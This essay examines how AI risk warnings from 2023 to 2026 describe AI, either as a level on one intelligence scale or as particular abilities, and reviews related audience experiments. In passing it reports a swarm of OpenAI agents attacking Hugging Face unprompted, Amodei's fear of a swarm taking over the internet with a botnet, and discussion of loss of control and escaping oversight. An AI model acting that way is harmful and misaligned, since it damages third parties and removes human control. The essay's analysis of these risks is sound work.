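Most people come across warnings about AI in open letters, interviews and news reports, which leave little room to explain that a machine might be superb at AI research and poor at politics. Some people who issue these warnings place AI at a level on a scale, as in "smarter than humans". Others predict that it will outperform people at nearly every task, a claim that depends little on how much weight each ability is given, because AI would be ahead on almost all of them. Others name particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, which researchers can test one at a time.

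### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Nearly 32,000 people have signed it.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" mostly makes claims about AI's overall level of intelligence. It warns of "human-competitive intelligence" and asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But it also mentions propaganda and job losses, neither of which requires a machine that can outsmart anyone. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" ranks AI systems without specifying how to measure power. This hardly mattered in 2023, because larger language models did better than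 smaller ones at nearly everything. But a laboratory could not have used the phrase to decide whether to stop training a system that was better than GPT-4 at designing proteins and worse at conversation.

The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They publicly rejected the letter within days of its publication, objecting that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from harm that companies are already causing, for example by exploiting workers.

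Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The sentence, included in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention intelligence or any ability that might lead to extinction. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to help.

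The statement left out how AI might threaten humanity, so people with different views on that could sign it together, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Readers also had to imagine the threat for themselves, and could have pictured a robot uprising. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, summarises an email to CBS in which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave some of the missing detail. His list of "numerous pathways" included the use of AI to create biological weapons.

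### Two definitions of superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another statement, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed.

The sentence that people signed doesn't define "superintelligence", but the institute has defined it in two ways. In the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, it means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. If researchers agreed on a list of 100 tasks, a system that beat everyone at 60 of them and lost at the other 40 would count as superintelligence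 under the press release, but not under the preamble.

The difference between "essentially all" and "most" would be large in a law. "Essentially all" is the clearer standard, but a ban that applied only at that point would permit the system with 60 wins, even if its wins included computer hacking and persuasion. "Most" would cover more of the dangerous systems, but it would lead to disputes about how to count tasks.

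Both definitions concern tasks, but within a day the press was describing superintelligence as a level on a scale. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) describes it as "AI systems more intelligent than humans". The journalists had a precedent in the press release itself, where Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, spoke of "smarter-than-human AI".

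The actor Stephen Fry, one of the signatories, said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. Neither of the earlier definitions mentions control, and those who warn of superintelligence have to show that people would lose it.

### Hinton's comparisons

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has helped put the single scale into everyday language. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has repeatedly said that he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He told BBC radio in December 2024 that people would be like three-year-olds next to advanced AI. On a podcast in June 2025, he suggested asking a chicken to find out what life is like when you are not the top intelligence.

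The comparison with chickens, like Yudkowsky's and Russell's comparisons with chimpanzees, illustrates what a large lead in intelligence would mean, but not how likely AI is to gain one. It is also a poor model of a machine that plans brilliantly but keeps making elementary mistakes, because people have no weakness that a chicken could exploit.

The comparison with three-year-olds leads to a different outcome, because adults have power over both small children and chickens but raise the children and eat the chickens. Hinton recognises that what happens to the weaker side depends on what the stronger side wants. His one clear exception to the rule is a baby, who largely controls its mother because evolution gave her instincts to respond to it. In August 2025 he proposed that researchers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI. So even by his own account, a lower place on the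 scale need not mean a loss of control.

His rule also holds only for large gaps in intelligence. Generals and heads of government have controlled physicists far cleverer than they were, because they had money, legal authority and soldiers. A machine slightly more intelligent than people might be controlled in the same way.

### Warnings about particular abilities

The warnings of 2026 are mostly more specific. More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February. The report treats cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, unreliable systems, loss of control and effects on jobs as separate risks, each with its own evidence. It also describes the abilities of AI as "jagged". In its discussion of loss of control, it examines which abilities a system would need to escape human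 oversight and how far current systems have developed them.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a later total of 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They were worried about AI systems' skill at AI research, and Fortune (2026) names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one of their central concerns.

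In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower AI progress for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

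Both reasons concern particular abilities and how AI systems behave, but the essay also briefly uses the ladder of nature. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He then explained that those models couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out serious cyberattacks. This explanation is more useful than the comparison with bacteria, since a reader can check it against a list of abilities.

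Amodei's proposal for "pacing" would slow the rate at which companies improve their models, but it mostly avoids the need to measure that rate on a scale with equal units. Outside evaluators with access like that of employees would check whether a company had taken enough time to make each model safe, which they could do without measuring how fast intelligence was rising.

| Warning | What it claims about AI | Type of claim | Request |
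|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Minds that compete with people and may outsmart them | Mostly a level | A pause of at least six months |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | AI could cause extinction | An outcome only | Global priority |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Outperforms everyone at most, or essentially all, cognitive tasks | Nearly every task | A conditional prohibition |
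| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Several separate risks | Particular abilities | No specific policy |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI may soon automate AI development | A particular ability | Tools for slowing down |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI builds AI, and swarms attack computers | Particular abilities | Slower progress, in three steps |

The wording of a warning does not always reveal what each signer believes about intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists set different priorities among the risks of AI, but Bengio signed all three statements from 2023 and 2025 and then chaired the report that treats the risks separately. In the 2025 press release he used yet another wording, saying that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years.

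Amodei has varied his wording just as much. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* quotes his January 2026 essay as expecting AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", which describes superiority at every task. Lockwood quotes a passage from the same essay about a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities", which describes a single rising line. By November, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". Word choice seems to depend at least as much on the text's length and readers as on a theory of intelligence. For example, a statement that hundreds of people have to agree on can't list abilities with the evidence for each.

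### "Super Intelligence" in official use

In September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence", the term for the top of the scale, as its name for all AI. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. Laws and existing regulations keep the old term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which reprints the order, describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

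The order justifies the new name by a rise in ability, stating that today's leading systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But its definition doesn't depend on a system's level of ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the clause, which gives the new term the same scope as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, including a spam filter. The same article describes superintelligence as a theoretical final stage, after narrow AI and AGI.

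The word therefore has two very different meanings. In the statement of October 2025, it refers to machines that nobody has built and that the signatories want governments to prohibit. In federal usage, it includes the software behind America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. An official who applied the federal definition to the statement would read it as a demand to ban all AI. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The adviser must also say whether the new definition should alter or replace the statutory definition of AI.

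On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, its commitments concern particular abilities. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and for models hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check that these controls work. None of this requires anyone to decide how intelligent a model is. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

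The United States and China also use different names for their talks on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can discuss incidents under either name, but the difference would matter if they drafted an agreement to limit "super intelligence", since one side might take that to mean all AI and the other only machines beyond the human level.

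Not everyone who signed the accord has adopted the new word. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the accord and a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but he still wrote "AI". He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits would apply to one ability, regardless of how well a system did at everything else.

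### Thresholds for separate abilities

AI companies had worked with separate thresholds for years before the accord. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) and rates each separately as High or Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024.

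These ratings give several dates, whereas the single scale would suggest only one. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025 and for cyber in February 2026. In September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A person waiting for AI to become "smarter than humans" would have had no reason to notice any of these three changes.

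*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. By this assessment, the model could greatly help a capable group without enabling it to make something new, a difference within one field that a single score for intelligence could not show.

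Government bodies do much the same. Britain's AI Security Institute reports separate results for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for loss of control. According to Fortune, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because US officials had found capabilities like those that led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models.

Separate thresholds also have weaknesses. Each company writes its own definitions and judges whether its models have met them, and a danger that nobody thought to list has no threshold. The July attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents cooperating, which a cyber test of one agent at a time could easily miss. A general measure of capability may be a useful warning, because if models have improved at nearly everything, examiners have a reason to look for dangers beyond their list.

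### Experiments on audiences

In their objection to the 2023 letter, Bender and Gebru argued that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harm. This is one of the few claims about these warnings that researchers have tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described immediate effects on society such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits.

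The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so worrying more about one risk means worrying less about the other. It is less relevant to parliamentary time, research grants or newspaper space, where subjects often do compete. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines rather than to years of coverage.

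They also do not test the single-scale picture on its own, because the headlines differed in the kind of risk they described. Someone can read that AI might cause extinction without learning how intelligent it is.

Other experiments have varied the name of the technology. Markus Langer and colleagues reported in 2022 on two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which people judged the same kind of decision-making system under names such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex the system seemed and, in some uses, how far people trusted it. These results make it plausible that the name "Super Intelligence" will change opinions too, but they give no reason to think it will improve them. The Future of Life Institute used the word "superintelligence" in a US poll, and according to Hardin, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should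 develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the campaign's support in the same poll when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent had supported the present course of unregulated development, but he apparently counted everyone else as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure. The poll also used only one wording, so it can't show how the wording affected the answers.

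No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the single-scale picture, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three versions of a warning, all with the same source and the same stated probability of disaster. The versions would say that AI will become smarter than humans, that it will outperform humans at nearly every task, or that it will be able to break into computers and help design pathogens. Researchers could measure how well each group understood the danger, how worried it was and which policies it supported. They could then show everyone a current model making a foolish mistake and record which group's concern fell most.

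### Likely effects of the picture

Without such an experiment, there is only indirect evidence of how the single-scale picture affects audiences. The best argument for using it is that people understand it immediately. Hinton needs only a sentence about chickens, whereas the International AI Safety Report has a chapter for each risk. Journalists also quickly turned "essentially all cognitive tasks" into "more intelligent than humans", which suggests that such warnings spread most easily in this form. But readers learn from Hinton's sentence only that losing control would be bad, not how it might happen or what anyone could do to prevent it.

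The single scale also encourages people to expect a single date when AI overtakes humans. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's research group in which AI becomes better than humans at virtually every task within about two years. If that date passes and humans are still better at some tasks, the public may conclude that the danger was imaginary, even if AI has by then become extremely good at hacking.

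Forecasts about one ability can also fail. According to Prospect, Hinton said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that AI would overtake radiologists and that hospitals should stop training them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Hinton, who has since withdrawn the forecast, was thinking of one skill, reading images, but a radiologist's job involves more than that. But when a specific forecast fails, people can see exactly what went wrong. If no swarm is able to take over the internet by late 2027, readers will know that Amodei's worry about the timing was mistaken and can reconsider that part of his argument.

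Critics also say the single-scale picture hides harm from systems that are still weak in some areas. For about 24 hours in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather, with debunked claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. The probable cause was a badly written instruction from the company, and the harm did not depend on Grok being more intelligent than people. The criticism fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results if it is about public attention, since their participants went on worrying about present harms. It is stronger if it is about rules, because a law that applied only to superintelligence, as the 2025 statement defines it, would have covered neither Grok nor the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

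The remaining claim is that people who picture intelligence as a single scale will dismiss a warning whenever a model does something silly. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found direct evidence of how people reason about this when they asked participants to predict how an AI model would do on standardised mathematics questions. Participants expected questions that are hard for humans to be hard for the model too. They lowered their expectations for harder questions after seeing it fail an easy one, and became more confident about easy questions after seeing it solve a hard one. But the model's results on these questions were unrelated to how hard people find them.

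Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2024 that such expectations can also make people trust a model too much. They collected about 19,000 examples of people revising their opinion of a system after seeing one of its answers, across 79 kinds of task. Where mistakes had serious consequences, stronger models sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers had led people to trust them with questions they got wrong.

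People in both studies seem to have thought of intelligence as a single scale without needing to see a diagram with a mouse and Einstein on it. They probably do so because the scale works fairly well for judging other people. If a warning mentions only "smarter than humans," people keep thinking this way, and a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word looks like proof that the danger is far away. A warning about a named ability helps people ask whether the model has that ability, which is a better question. Miscounting letters is hardly evidence about whether the same model can find a hole in a bank's security.
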